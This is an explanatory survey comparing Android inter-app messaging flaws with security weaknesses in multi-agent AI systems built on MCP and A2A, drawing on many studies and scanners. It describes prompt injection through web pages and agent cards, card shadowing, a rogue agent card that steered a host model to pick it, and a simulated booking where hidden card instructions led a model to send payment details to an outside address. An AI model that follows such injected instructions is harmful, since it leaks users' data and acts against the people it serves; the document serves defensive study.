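# Attacks on messages between AI agents, compared with the flaws of Android inter-app messaging

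## How Android apps and AI agents send each other messages

Android, Google's operating system for phones, tablets and other devices, keeps apps from different developers separate but lets them cooperate by sending messages. For example, a contacts app can send a street address to a map app instead of including its own map. This saves developers a lot of work, but it also makes attacks possible. *Analyzing Inter-Application Communication in Android* (Chin, Felt and colleagues, 2011) describes how a malicious app could intercept messages meant for another app, or send forged ones to an app that did not expect them.

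AI agents now cooperate in a similar way. An agent is a language model with instructions, memory and tools, such as functions that search the web or read a mailbox, and it can act on a user's behalf. Several agents can divide a job and send each other requests and results. Sometimes different companies built these agents, and they deserve different degrees of trust. The more closely each part of agent messaging resembles its Android counterpart, the more Android's past flaws can help us predict attacks on agents.

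### Android's isolated apps

Android gives every app its own user ID, a number older systems assigned to each human user, and runs the app in its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* page, an app cannot by default read another app's data or dial the phone, and escaping the sandbox generally requires breaking the kernel's security.

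On a traditional desktop computer, a program runs with all the powers of the person logged in, so ransomware can encrypt that person's files without defeating any security boundary. Android's designers rejected that model. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2021), written from inside Google, states that Android does not treat an app as a fully authorised agent of its user. It also commits the platform to letting developers define their own interfaces and offer them to other apps, and to letting users install apps from any source. Messages therefore cross the boundaries between apps by design, and some senders will be hostile.

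An Android app consists of components, and a message goes to one of these. An activity is a screen that the user sees. A service works in the background, for example to download a file. A broadcast receiver handles announcements sent to many apps at once, such as the notice that the device has started up. A content provider is a database that other apps can query. The first three receive intents, which are Android's message objects for requesting an action from a component and may carry data.

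### How an intent finds its recipient

The sender of an intent can specify the name of a component, an action such as "view" or "send", the data to act on, a category, and any number of extra values. If the sender names a component, the intent is explicit and Android delivers it to that component. If not, the intent is implicit, and Android looks for an app that can perform the action.

A component can receive implicit intents only if it has an intent filter. The developer writes the filter into the manifest, a configuration file that comes with the app, and lists the actions, data types and categories that the component accepts. An image editor's filter might list the "edit" action and all image types. Android compares each implicit intent with the filters on the device, and a filter matches only if it covers the intent's action, data type and all of its categories. When several activities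 match, the user picks one from a dialog, unless a default is already set. There is no such dialog for services, and in 2011 Android picked a matching service at random. Since Android 5.0, it has not let apps connect to a service through an implicit intent, according to the intent guide in Google's Android Developers documentation.

Chin and colleagues warn developers not to use intent filters to control access. A sender can bypass a filter by addressing the component explicitly, and any developer can declare a filter for an action that their app performs badly or dishonestly. Access depends on whether a component is exported. According to Android Developers' *android:exported* page, any app can launch an exported component by its exact name, but only the same app, apps with the same user ID and privileged parts of the system can launch one that is not exported. Developers have often exported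 components by accident. In 2011, adding a filter to a component exported it, and up to Android 4.1.1, content providers were open unless the developer closed them. Android 12 and later will not install an app if a component has a filter and the developer has not stated whether to export it.

A developer can also demand that the sender hold a particular permission. De Luca and Luna (2020), in *Towards a certified reference monitor of the Android 10 permission system*, distinguish three levels:

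- Android grants **normal** permissions automatically, because they carry little risk.
- **Dangerous** permissions cover sensitive data or functions and need the user's approval. Since Android 6 the app requests them while it runs, where earlier versions settled the matter at installation.
- An app gets a **signature** permission only if its developer signed it with the same certificate as the app that defined the permission.

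Mayrhofer and colleagues list two more classes. One is for apps that the manufacturer installs, and the other is for especially risky powers, such as reading notifications, that the user must switch on in the settings.

Permissions guard the system's own functions in the same way. When an app requests the device's location, the location service checks whether that app's user ID holds the location permission. How well a permission protects a component depends on the permission's level. As Chin and colleagues point out, a component behind a normal permission is practically unprotected because any app can get the permission by requesting it, while a signature permission restricts access to apps from one developer.

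All these messages travel over Binder, a kernel mechanism that attaches the sender's user ID. A service or content provider can read that ID while it handles a call, but most recipients of intents cannot. *Scippa* (Backes, Bugiel and Gerling, 2014) traced this to two causes. First, a system service relays every intent in a second Binder transmission, which carries the relay's ID instead of the original sender's. Second, the receiving app usually passes the intent to its main thread, where even the relay's ID is no longer available. The relay has the original sender's ID and can check whether that sender holds the permission the recipient requires, but the recipient's own code generally has no sender ID to check.

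Since Android 14, a broadcast receiver can read the identity of an intent's sender if the sender opted in to sharing it, according to Android Developers' advice on validating callers. Android Developers' *ComponentCaller* reference describes a similar arrangement for activities from Android 15, with exceptions for apps that share a user ID and for certain system apps. Chromium's *Android IPC Security Considerations*, an undated guide for developers of the Chrome browser, is therefore now a little too strong in calling it "fundamentally impossible" to determine who sent an intent. But a malicious sender has no reason to opt in, so the feature helps only in apps whose code rejects unidentified senders.

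### Agents, tools and the protocols between them

In many multi-agent systems, the user's request goes first to an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the task, hands the parts to other agents, called sub-agents, and combines their results. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, also describes systems in which agents work as equals and share state. In both arrangements, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a faulty or hostile result can spread.

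Each agent runs in a loop. The model reads its context, which holds its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. It then proposes an action, usually a call to a tool. The software around the model carries out or refuses the call, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again.

Two standards cover most of the traffic between AI agents and the tools and other agents they work with. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent call tools that separate server programs offer, and the model chooses among these tools based on their descriptions. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. Google published A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. By August more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Under A2A, the client sees none of the other agent's tools,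 memory, model or plans. An agent that accepts work over A2A will often call MCP servers to do it.

An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a small file that tells clients what the agent is, what skills it has, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The card is usually at a fixed path on the agent's web domain. Ghumare advises developers to leave the card public and require authentication at the endpoint that accepts work, since a new client has to read the card before it can know how to log in. Each piece of work is a task, which has an identifier, a history and a state such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". Messages within a task can contain text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. The agent returns its output as an artifact.

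### One request in each system

Suppose a user taps a street address in a contacts app, an example from Chin and colleagues. The contacts app creates an intent with the action "view" and the address as its data. The intent is implicit because it names no recipient. The app sends it over Binder to Android's relay service, and Android compares it with the filters of the installed apps. Two map apps match, so Android shows a dialog and the user picks one. Android then starts that app's map activity and delivers the intent, and the activity reads the address and draws the map. If the map app holds the location permission, it can also mark the user's location. Sending the intent does not give the contacts app access to that location.

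Suppose the user asks an AI assistant to plan a drive to the airport. The assistant's orchestrator has no routing tool, so it fetches the agent card of a mapping company's agent. The orchestrator's model reads the skills on the card, which are free text with a few sample requests, and chooses this agent. The client software then sends a message using the first connection type listed on the card that it supports. In Ghumare's sample code, the message is a plain English sentence requesting a toll-free route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport.

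The company's server opens a task, and a second model reads that sentence and chooses which tools to call, perhaps a traffic service that it reaches through MCP. A2A does not describe this step. The server reports that the task is in progress, sends the route as an artifact, and marks the task as completed. The route then enters the orchestrator's context, where the first model uses it to answer the user or take a further step, such as ordering a taxi.

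Nothing went wrong in either case, but the two systems chose the recipient and handled the message differently. Android compared fields to narrow the choice of recipient, and the user made the final pick. In the agent system, a model made the pick itself based on an advertisement. The map activity's code had a fixed use for the address it received, while the company's model had to interpret a sentence to work out the request.

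### What the two systems have in common

Both systems consist of isolated parts with unequal permissions that share a channel for messages. These features matter in combination. Isolation stops a part with few permissions from seizing data or functions directly, and so its best remaining route is a message to a part that has more. The closest counterparts are these:

| Function | Android | AI agents |
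|---|---|---|
| Isolated part | App with its own user ID and process | Agent with its own context and tools |
| Message | Intent | A2A message, MCP tool call |
| Published description | Intent filter | Agent card, MCP tool description |
| Choice of recipient | Android matches fields; the user may choose between activities | A model reads descriptions, or a developer fixes the recipient in advance |
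| Entry point | Exported component | A2A endpoint, and any text that reaches the model |
| Limit on actions | Permissions tied to the user ID | Tools and credentials that the agent holds |
| Sender's identity | Available to services and content providers, mostly missing for intents | Authentication covers the connection, and not the origin of each piece of text |

Some of these matches are loose. Agents vary widely in how isolated they are. Two companies' agents that communicate over A2A normally run on separate machines, whereas the sub-agents of a single product may share a process, files and the user's credentials, with only their contexts kept separate. Agents also lack a central enforcer like Android's system service, which handles every intent on a device under rules that all apps must accept. A2A connects two servers directly, and each side enforces the rules its operator has set.

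Android gives no app the user's full authority. People deploy an AI agent to act for them, so they tend to give it access to their mail, files and accounts. An agent in the middle of an agent system can therefore hold more authority than a typical app, and it takes requests from parts of the system that hold much less.

### The confused deputy

The problem that can arise there is usually called the confused deputy, a name older than Android. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. The staff wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics in a file in that directory, so they gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file for the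 compiler to write debugging output to.

The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler's licence allowed it. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

This happened without a break-in. The user was the requester, the party that sends a message, and the compiler was the deputy, the party that receives the message and acts with its own permissions. Hardy described the compiler as running with authority from two sources. It was supposed to write statistics under its own licence and debugging output under the user's authority, but it could not indicate to the operating system which authority applied to a given file.

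Hardy saw problems with the obvious repairs. Checking for the name of the billing file would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. To send output to a file, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, so a user without one for the billing records could not send output there.

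On Android the same pattern is called permission re-delegation, in which a deputy performs a privileged action for a requester that lacks permission for it. An app can also hand over its authority deliberately with a pending intent, which lets the recipient act under the identity of the app that created it.

In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the staff later gave the compiler its licence. Connecting a new tool to an agent is the same sort of change. If the routing agent is given a tool for sending mail, a message that could previously have caused nothing worse than a bad route may now cause the agent to send mail, even though no one has changed the part of the system that receives messages.

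### Fixed code and interpreted text

The resemblance between the two systems weakens here. An Android component can do only what its code allows with a message. If someone replaces the street address with a request for the user's text messages, the map activity searches for a place with that name and presumably finds none. To get further, an attacker needs a path through the existing code from the exported component to something valuable. Such paths exist, and Chin and colleagues found many weaknesses in real apps. But the paths are there before any message arrives, so a developer or an outside analyst can search the app for them.

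An agent interprets the message and may respond with any tool it has. Its model receives the user's instructions, the other agent's request, web page text and tool results in one context, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions to follow from material to work on. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a web page about road closures could contain a sentence addressed to AI models, and a routing agent that reads the page might act on that sentence even though the request it received was harmless.

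The compiler at Tymshare mixed up two authorities at one point in its code, where it opened a file. In an agent, this can happen at every step, because each tool result goes back into the context that produces the next action. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read a mailbox. The text in its context determines whether it uses that permission to summarise meeting notes or to pick out password-reset links. A check of the permission alone would allow both.

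The survey also offers a proof that no verifier can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will stay within its permissions. The proof relies on the halting problem, the result that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. An agent could be instructed to simulate a program and to carry out a forbidden deletion if, and only if, that program stops. A perfect verifier would have to know whether the program stops, which would require solving the halting problem, and that is impossible.

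The proof has limited relevance to the comparison because the same construction works for ordinary software, including Android apps. Analysts still use imperfect tools to find real flaws in apps, and the software around an agent can still block a forbidden call when the agent attempts it. In practice, apps and agents differ in what an analyst can examine. An app's code lists the operations it can perform and the conditions under which it performs them. For an agent, the analyst has a list of its tools and its instructions, but the sequence of calls is determined only when the model reads a particular message.

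This contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some Android apps launch an intent that arrived inside another intent, which lets the sender influence what the app does next. Android 12 introduced a debugging feature that warns developers about this. Agent developers can surround a model with ordinary code, accept structured data instead of free text, and give the model fewer tools. An attacker who manipulates a routing agent that has only a routing tool will get little more than a bad route. But that route then goes back to the orchestrator, whose model reads it as text and probably has more tools.

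## What measurements of Android apps found, and what code analysis can find in agents

In 2011, Chin and colleagues used a tool called ComDroid to search Android apps for messages another app could intercept and components another app could misuse. ComDroid is a static analyser, which examines an app's code without running it. Later researchers refined the method, and in 2026 several groups applied it to AI agents.

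### How ComDroid follows an intent

ComDroid works on the compiled code that users install, because most developers do not publish their source code. A separate program first turns this code into readable instructions. ComDroid then examines each method (a named block of code) that handles an intent. It follows the intent from where the method creates or receives it to the call that sends it, and records whether the code names a recipient, whether it sets an action or flags, and whether it attaches extra data. ComDroid issues a warning if an implicit intent can reach a sending call and no strong permission, such as a signature permission, limits who may receive it.

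For incoming messages, ComDroid reads the manifest and lists the exported components that no strong permission protects. Apps can also register broadcast receivers while they run, so the tool searches the code for those. It leaves out the app's opening screen, which is public but seldom useful to an attacker.

ComDroid also misses some flaws. It follows an intent through only one further method call, and it ignores pending intents. If the code names a recipient in one branch but not in another, ComDroid treats the intent as explicit and gives no warning.

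### What the tool found in 100 apps

Chin and colleagues ran ComDroid on 100 popular apps from Google's app store, half of them paid and half free. It reported 1,414 exposed surfaces: 1,013 intents that another app might intercept and 401 components that another app might send intents to. The researchers picked 20 of the apps at random and checked all 181 warnings for those apps by hand, reading the disassembled code, using the apps and, where necessary, writing test attacks.

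| Weakness | Share of the 100 apps with a warning | Warnings in the 20 reviewed apps | Vulnerabilities among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast that another app could read or block | 44% | 14 | 3 |
| Intent that could open another app's activity | 97% | 105 | 16 |
| Intent that could reach another app's service | 19% | 5 | 0 |
| Receiver open to forged broadcasts | 56% | 31 | 13 |
| Receiver that does not check for a genuine system broadcast | 13% | 4 | 1 |
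| Activity that any app can open | 57% | 19 | 0 |
| Service that any app can start | 14% | 3 | 1 |

The 97% figure makes the apps look worse than they were, because a single implicit intent was enough to count an app. On average, only 27.7% of the intents that opened an activity were exposed.

The review found 34 vulnerabilities in 12 of the 20 apps. Attackers could exploit 20 of the vulnerabilities without the user's help, and 13 of those were in receivers that acted on forged broadcasts. Attackers could exploit the other 14 vulnerabilities only by tricking the user, for example into choosing a malicious app from Android's dialog.

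### Why most warnings were not vulnerabilities

Fewer than one warning in five pointed to a vulnerability. Another 16 pointed to programming mistakes that did no harm. The reviewers could not classify 25, often because they did not know whether the developer had meant to expose the component. They classed the remaining 106 as false positives, but ComDroid had misread the code in only six. In the other 100, the attack would have worked but only annoyed the user, for instance by switching on a flashlight.

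This limit comes more from the method than from the program. In code, an app that deliberately offers a function to other apps looks the same as one that exposes it by accident. To identify a flaw, someone has to know what the developer intended and what harm the exposure would cause.

One of the reviewed apps, ICE: In Case of Emergency, shows how a developer could get this wrong. The app let a paramedic read the owner's medical details from a locked phone. Two of its broadcast receivers listened for announcements that only Android may send, such as the notice that the phone has started up. Registering for these announcements made the receivers public, and the developer had not added a check that an incoming intent was such an announcement. Any app could therefore send an intent directly to these receivers and trigger the same reaction. Several of ICE's receivers reacted to a message by temporarily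 removing the app from the locked screen, where a paramedic would look for it.

Chin and colleagues separately reviewed ten popular financial and commercial apps. These exposed few components and mostly used explicit intents, but four still had vulnerabilities. One sent an implicit intent to open a bank's login page, which a malicious app could have intercepted to show a fake page. The other three tried to address a service by writing its class name in the action field. Another app could declare a filter for that action, take over the connection and disable the features that relied on it. The researchers concluded that no flaw put financial information at risk. The first app seems to be an exception, since a fake login page could collect a password.

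The study also estimated how many of its 1,414 warnings changes to Android could have prevented. Delivering implicit intents within the sender's own app whenever a component there could accept them would have removed 106. A narrower rule for when an intent filter exports a component would have removed another 50. Android 12 also addresses accidental exports, by requiring developers to state whether a component with a filter should be exported. Even with both changes, most of the warnings would have remained, so developers still had to check their own apps.

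### Better maps and live tests

Two years later, *Effective Inter-Component Communication Mapping in Android with Epicc* (Octeau, McDaniel and colleagues, 2013) presented a tool that follows intents across a whole app and keeps the results of different branches separate. If a banking app names an intent's recipient in one branch but not in the other, Epicc reports both possibilities.

The researchers ran Epicc on 348 randomly chosen apps and 838 popular ones. It determined the relevant fields unambiguously at over 93% of the places where these apps sent or received messages. On the same apps, ComDroid flagged 44,869 potential weaknesses and Epicc flagged 34,002. The researchers checked some of ComDroid's extra flags, and all of those were false, often because the flagged code could never run. They had not yet checked how many of Epicc's flags were real vulnerabilities, so the comparison gives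 no new estimate of how common such flaws were. Apps were still widely exposed, since permissions protected only 5% of the exported components in the popular apps and 6% in the random sample.

Epicc is guaranteed to find every message only if the app does not use reflection, a technique in which a program chooses at run time which code to call. Of the 838 popular apps, 776 used reflection.

Another way to find flaws is to run the app. IntentDroid sends test messages to running apps and observes how the apps respond, using debug breakpoints, which pause a program at chosen instructions. It found 150 vulnerabilities in 80 popular apps and caught 92% of the flaws a security expert identified by hand. Chin and colleagues, who had considered this approach for ComDroid, noted that a live test can confirm a flaw by exploiting it, but it is hard to bring an app into every state where a flaw might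 appear.

Reading app code has since become harder. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many apps now mix several programming languages, and some frameworks put the app's logic into forms the older tools cannot read. More developers also disguise their code to protect it.

### Apps that pool their permissions

ComDroid and IntentDroid look for flaws in apps that aren't malicious. In collusion, two apps deliberately combine their permissions. Octeau and colleagues describe one app that requests the user's location and another that requests network access. Neither request looks suspicious, but the first app can pass the location to the second, which sends it to a stranger.

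*Collusive Data Leak and More* (Bosu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) looked for such pairs among 110,150 apps, of which 100,206 were popular apps from Google Play and 9,944 were known malware. These apps form about six billion possible pairs, far too many to examine one by one. The paper's tool, DIALDroid, therefore analyses each app once and stores two lists in a database. One contains the places where an app puts sensitive data into an intent. The other contains the places where an app takes data from an intent and sends it elsewhere, for example to a file, a log or the internet. A query then matches the two lists using Android's rules for delivering intents. Analysing the apps took 6,340 hours of computing time, and the matching took 82 minutes.

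Among the Google Play apps, DIALDroid found 16,712 pairs in which the sender passed on sensitive data that the receiver had no permission to obtain itself, and the receiver then leaked it. Only 33 sending apps accounted for all of these pairs. One app that displayed Muslim prayer times put the user's location into an implicit intent that 1,540 other apps could accept. The developer is unlikely to have arranged to collude with that many apps.

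Other details also suggest that most of these leaks were accidents, or were not leaks in practice:

- DIALDroid found no pair that used an explicit intent, although colluding developers would know each other's component names.
- Across all 110,150 apps, 97% of the places where data got out were logs or stored preferences. When the researchers counted only web connections and text messages, the 16,712 pairs shrank to 325.
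- The researchers read the code of ten flagged pairs. In five of them, the receiver's manifest claimed to accept data that its code could not process. DIALDroid had produced no false alarms on a set of test apps, where it found 22 of 24 leaks.

Malware made up 9% of the apps but was the source of 52% of the collusive data leaks, so some of the leaks may well have been deliberate. Bosu and colleagues say they could not infer the developers' intentions from the code.

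### What an agent's code shows

An agent's code leaves out much of what the program will do, as well as what the developer intended. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small program in which a research agent can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email if a person approves. An ordinary analyser would miss these connections because the code contains no direct calls between the parts. The developer declares the connections, and a framework (a library for building agents) carries them out.

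Their tool, AgentFlow, recognises 143 of these declarations from five frameworks. It builds a graph of the agents, their instructions, tools and shared memory, the handoffs between them, and the points where someone must approve an action. A developer can use the graph to see, for example, that text from a web search could influence an email, and that there is an approval step between the two.

The graph cannot show in advance whether the research agent will search the web or hand over the work, or whether the second agent will try to send anything, so AgentFlow includes every path that the program allows. The only condition on a path may be a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "only email people the user knows". A checker can find that sentence, but the model may not obey it.

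Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 open-source agent projects. In 238 of them, it found paths by which text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands. The researchers checked the code behind 100 of these reports and confirmed 73. Of the other 27, 25 had a real path, but it led to something less serious, such as a read-only database query or a calculator. Most of ComDroid's false positives were of the same kind. The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported path, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. They judged all of these cases from source code, so a confirmed path does not show that an attacker could get a model to follow it.

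*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) shows that a sensitive operation in an agent's code need not be a vulnerability. Cui's analyser listed 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, in 67 agent projects. It traced an input to 41% of them and found signs of a safeguard for 13%. Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 were not vulnerabilities because of safeguards or limits on use. The 22 were not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how many of the remaining operations are vulnerable.

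In Cui's results, the analyser traced an input to 84% of file-writing operations but only 11% of calls to external tools. This difference partly reflects how the analyser works, but it means the analyser was weak at the point where an agent sends a message to another program.

### Checking MCP servers and configurations

MCP servers are easier to examine with code analysis than agents are, because many of them are conventional programs in which fixed code reads the fields of a request and acts on them. Such a server resembles an exported Android component more closely than an agent does.

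*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) introduces MCP-BiFlow, an analyser that follows data in both directions. It checks whether values in a request can reach a dangerous operation, and whether untrusted material, such as a web page, can reach the reply that the model will read. It found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities. Four existing scanners each found between one and 11, mainly because developers register MCP tools in many ways and the scanners did not recognise where requests enter the program or did not follow them far enough.

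Hou and colleagues then applied MCP-BiFlow to 15,452 server projects. It produced 549 groups of warnings, and they manually confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. In the first round of review, they rejected 216 of the groups, most often because the user's input did not control where a request went.

The check on replies is harder to interpret. One of the known vulnerabilities is in a server that fetches web pages and returns their content. The tool is therefore meant to pass untrusted text to the model, just as many of the exported components that ComDroid flagged were meant to be public. The analyser can establish that the text will reach the model, but the effect depends on the model and its other tools.

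A scanner can also read configuration files, which correspond roughly to Android's manifests. In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) present a tool that checks agent code and searches MCP configurations for problems such as access to too many files, missing authentication and servers from unverified sources. It found 40 of the 42 flaws in a test set that they assembled themselves, and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 of the flaws and raised no false alarms. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that its checker for a narrower task, recognising whether a server checks its caller's authorisation, found over 90% of such checks.

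*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes MCPSEC, which looks for vulnerabilities without the code by reading only the descriptions that MCP servers publish of their tools. It found 94 of 95 confirmed prompt injection vulnerabilities, while a general AI agent given the same task found 81. These figures count only confirmed vulnerabilities, so they don't measure how many false alarms the method raises. The result is still plausible, because a tool's description can be enough to identify a risk. For example, if the description says that the tool reads incoming email, then text from strangers will reach the model.

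Static analysis works well on the conventional parts of agent systems and can map what each agent can do. A developer can use the map to remove a tool or add an approval step before an attack occurs. However, static analysis cannot show that an agent with both untrusted input and powerful tools will behave safely. It is also not an enforced protection for agents. MCP-BiFlow and AgentFlow are research prototypes, and Agent Audit is an open-source tool that protects only the projects whose developers choose to use it.

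### Watching agents and servers run

Running the software can reveal some flaws that static analysis misses, as it did on Android. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its static analyser caught both of the servers written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, a language it could not read properly. Running the servers in a sandbox caught all seven JavaScript servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports live tests of 414 MCP servers on the public internet, which led to 68 registered security advisories. Earlier static studies had covered up to 67,057 entries in MCP registries without testing any running servers.

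To track information through an agent's model, a tool has to follow it even after the model rewords it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested a system for this, NeuroTaint, on 400 scenarios. Information flowed from a source to a sensitive action in 200 of them, and NeuroTaint detected 187 of these flows. It found 28 of the 30 that crossed between agents or sessions, while a comparison system, FIDES, found five. In the 200 scenarios without such a flow, NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms, including one for every scenario in a group of 14 with several sources or overlapping topics.

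## Messages that reach the wrong recipient

Android matches implicit intents against filters that the receiving apps' developers write, and it can't check whether an app will handle an intent honestly. In 2011, a malicious app could therefore receive other apps' messages by declaring a filter that matched them.

An orchestrator that picks agents or tools by reading their descriptions has the same weakness, because whoever offers the agent or tool also writes the description. A second weakness is that a model reads the description as text, so instructions hidden in it can change what the model does next.

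### Interception on Android

Broadcasts were the easiest messages to intercept, since Android delivers them to every matching receiver. Chin and colleagues describe an eavesdropper that declares a very broad filter and reads every unprotected broadcast on the device, with no sign to the sender or the user. "Sticky" broadcasts stay available after delivery, so even a receiver that registers later can read them. "Ordered" broadcasts go to one receiver at a time, and receivers set their own priority. A malicious receiver could put itself first, then cancel the message or change the result passed to the others.

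Nationwide Bus, an app with bus times for Korean cities, used public broadcasts to pass bus information between its own components. Other apps could read them and learn roughly where the user was. Chin and colleagues found that developers often treated an intent's action as an address, for instance by putting their app's name in it. Any other app could list that action in a filter, even though it looked unique.

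For activities, Android's dialog for choosing an app gave the user a chance to avoid the malicious one. An attacker could get around this by giving the app a misleading name. They could also offer something useful, such as a browser, and wait for the user to make it the default, which stopped the dialog from appearing. If a charity's app then opened its payment page through an implicit intent, the attacker's app could show a fake page and collect the card details. The user was unlikely to notice because Android did not show which app a screen belonged to.

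Services have no screen, and Android picked one at random if several matched a message. If one malicious service and one genuine service matched, the malicious one would presumably have received the message about half the time. It could keep the data and send back a false reply.

Senders had few ways to prevent this. They could require recipients of most broadcasts to hold a permission, but they could not require this of activities or services. The only dependable way to protect a message to an activity or service was to name the recipient.

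### Choosing an agent by its description

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a client find an agent card at a fixed path on the agent's web domain, in a registry, or through the client's own configuration. Its sample card lists a "Traffic-Aware Route Optimizer" that accounts for road closures and the user's preferences.

A2A does not define what any skill means. As Ghumare points out, a developer has to write a routing table that assigns tasks to agents, or let a model match them. If a model does the matching, the skill descriptions work like Android's filters, and judging by Android's history, agents will win tasks by making false claims about what they can do.

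Exaggeration could be even more effective with agents than it was on Android. An app's filter either matched an intent or didn't, so a malicious app could at best become one of several candidates. A model compares the candidates and picks the one that seems best, so a dishonest agent can beat an honest one by promising more.

Agent cards introduce a new risk, because a card enters a model's context, where instructions hidden in it can act as a prompt injection. Android compared the fields of a filter with the fields of an intent, and nothing in a filter could make Android do anything else.

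According to Ghumare, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified two attacks on agent cards. In "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send work. In "context poisoning", the attacker puts instructions in the card's descriptions or sample requests. Ghumare advises developers to treat both the addresses in a card and the text it supplies to a model as untrusted input.

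### Tests with false agent cards

SpiderLabs, a research team at the security company LevelBlue, tested whether an agent could get tasks through its card alone. In the test, described in *Agent In the Middle*, a host agent could choose between four dummy agents, all on one computer. One repeated the user's words, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth, named RogueAgent, had a card that described it as very good at everything and included an instruction to always pick it. When the tester asked for the value of one British pound in US dollars, the host picked RogueAgent instead of the currency converter.

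The model's written reasoning shows that it identified the currency converter as the directly relevant agent. It chose RogueAgent anyway because of its supposed general superiority and the promise that it would prioritise tasks. This was a single trial with an unnamed model, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. The card also combined a false claim with an instruction, so the test can't separate their effects. A card with only the false claim would be a closer match to a false Android filter.

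This attack works only if the host already has the malicious agent on its list. LevelBlue suggests an attacker could take over an agent already there, or find a way to add one. It considers MCP less exposed than A2A because MCP mostly connected programs on the same machine. However, *Exposed by Design* tested MCP servers on the public internet, so that assumption is no longer safe.

*Agent Card Poisoning* (March 2026), from Keysight, which sells network testing products, describes a simulated hotel booking in which the attacker did not need to win a task dishonestly. The host agent had tools for sending web requests, running code and passing tasks to other agents. It collected the agent cards in advance and, when a user asked for a booking, put the cards' full text into the model's prompt with the request.

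The hotel agent's card contained hidden instructions. The model followed them and sent the whole booking, including the name, travel dates and payment card details, to an outside address. It then passed the task to the hotel agent as usual. Both steps looked to the host like ordinary uses of approved tools.

Keysight doesn't name the model or report a success rate, and it sells a product that simulates this attack. Still, the damage could be so large because the host gave the model that read the cards both the payment details and a tool that could send them anywhere. If a separate model without those details or tools had chosen the agent, the same instructions could have influenced its choice but could not have made it send the data.

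### Phone agents and imitation apps

Some agents operate an Android phone for the user by opening apps, reading the screen and tapping buttons, so they can inherit Android's old flaws.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, tested nine phone agents. Five were frameworks, most of which controlled the phone from a computer, and four were unnamed commercial agents. In three of the tests, the researchers installed an app that imitated a genuine one and checked which app the agent opened or sent data to. They could not run these tests on two of the frameworks.

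| What the researchers imitated | Three frameworks | Four commercial agents |
|---|---|---|
| An app's name and icon | Fooled all three in 10 of 10 trials | Fooled none |
| An app's package name | Fooled none | Fooled all four |
| A link that opens an app | Fooled none | Fooled all four |

These results depend on how each agent opens apps. The three frameworks find an icon on the home screen and tap it, so they opened apps with copied icons. The commercial agents have Android open an app through a link or by its package name, the app's unique identifier on the device. Copied icons had no effect on them, but a copied package name or link did.

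The package name test needed unusual conditions. Android doesn't allow two apps with the same package name on one device, so the researchers first replaced the real WeChat, Google Maps and clock apps with imitations. An attacker would have to do the same, or target someone who hadn't installed the real app.

In the link test, a malicious app registered the same links as Meituan, a food delivery app, and Amap, a map app. The Meituan link contained the user's search, and the Amap link contained a journey's start and destination, which could reveal a home address. This is the same attack as the implicit intent interception described in 2011, except that an agent now sends the intent. Chin and colleagues had already noted that a malicious iPhone app could also register for another app's links.

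The researchers also made one framework, Mobile-Agent-v2, check the screen against the user's instruction before each action. Apps with copied icons had fooled it in all ten trials before this change, but they did not fool it afterward.

Broadcast interception has also returned. Some frameworks that control a phone from a computer enter text by broadcasting it to a keyboard app on the phone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, found that any other app on the phone could register to receive this broadcast without a permission. They asked five frameworks to create a calendar event containing a person's name and an account number. In three of the frameworks, another app captured the sensitive text in all 20 trials.

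One of the three, Open-AutoGLM, sends all of its text this way. The other two use broadcasts only for characters that Android's standard typing command can't handle, such as Chinese characters, so the researchers chose a name that contained some. The attack did not work on the remaining two frameworks because they never broadcast text. The tests ran on Android 14 and 15, so the old weakness still exists in current versions when a developer sends private data in an unprotected broadcast. A broadcast addressed to the keyboard app alone, as Chin and colleagues recommended for private data, would not have reached the eavesdropper.

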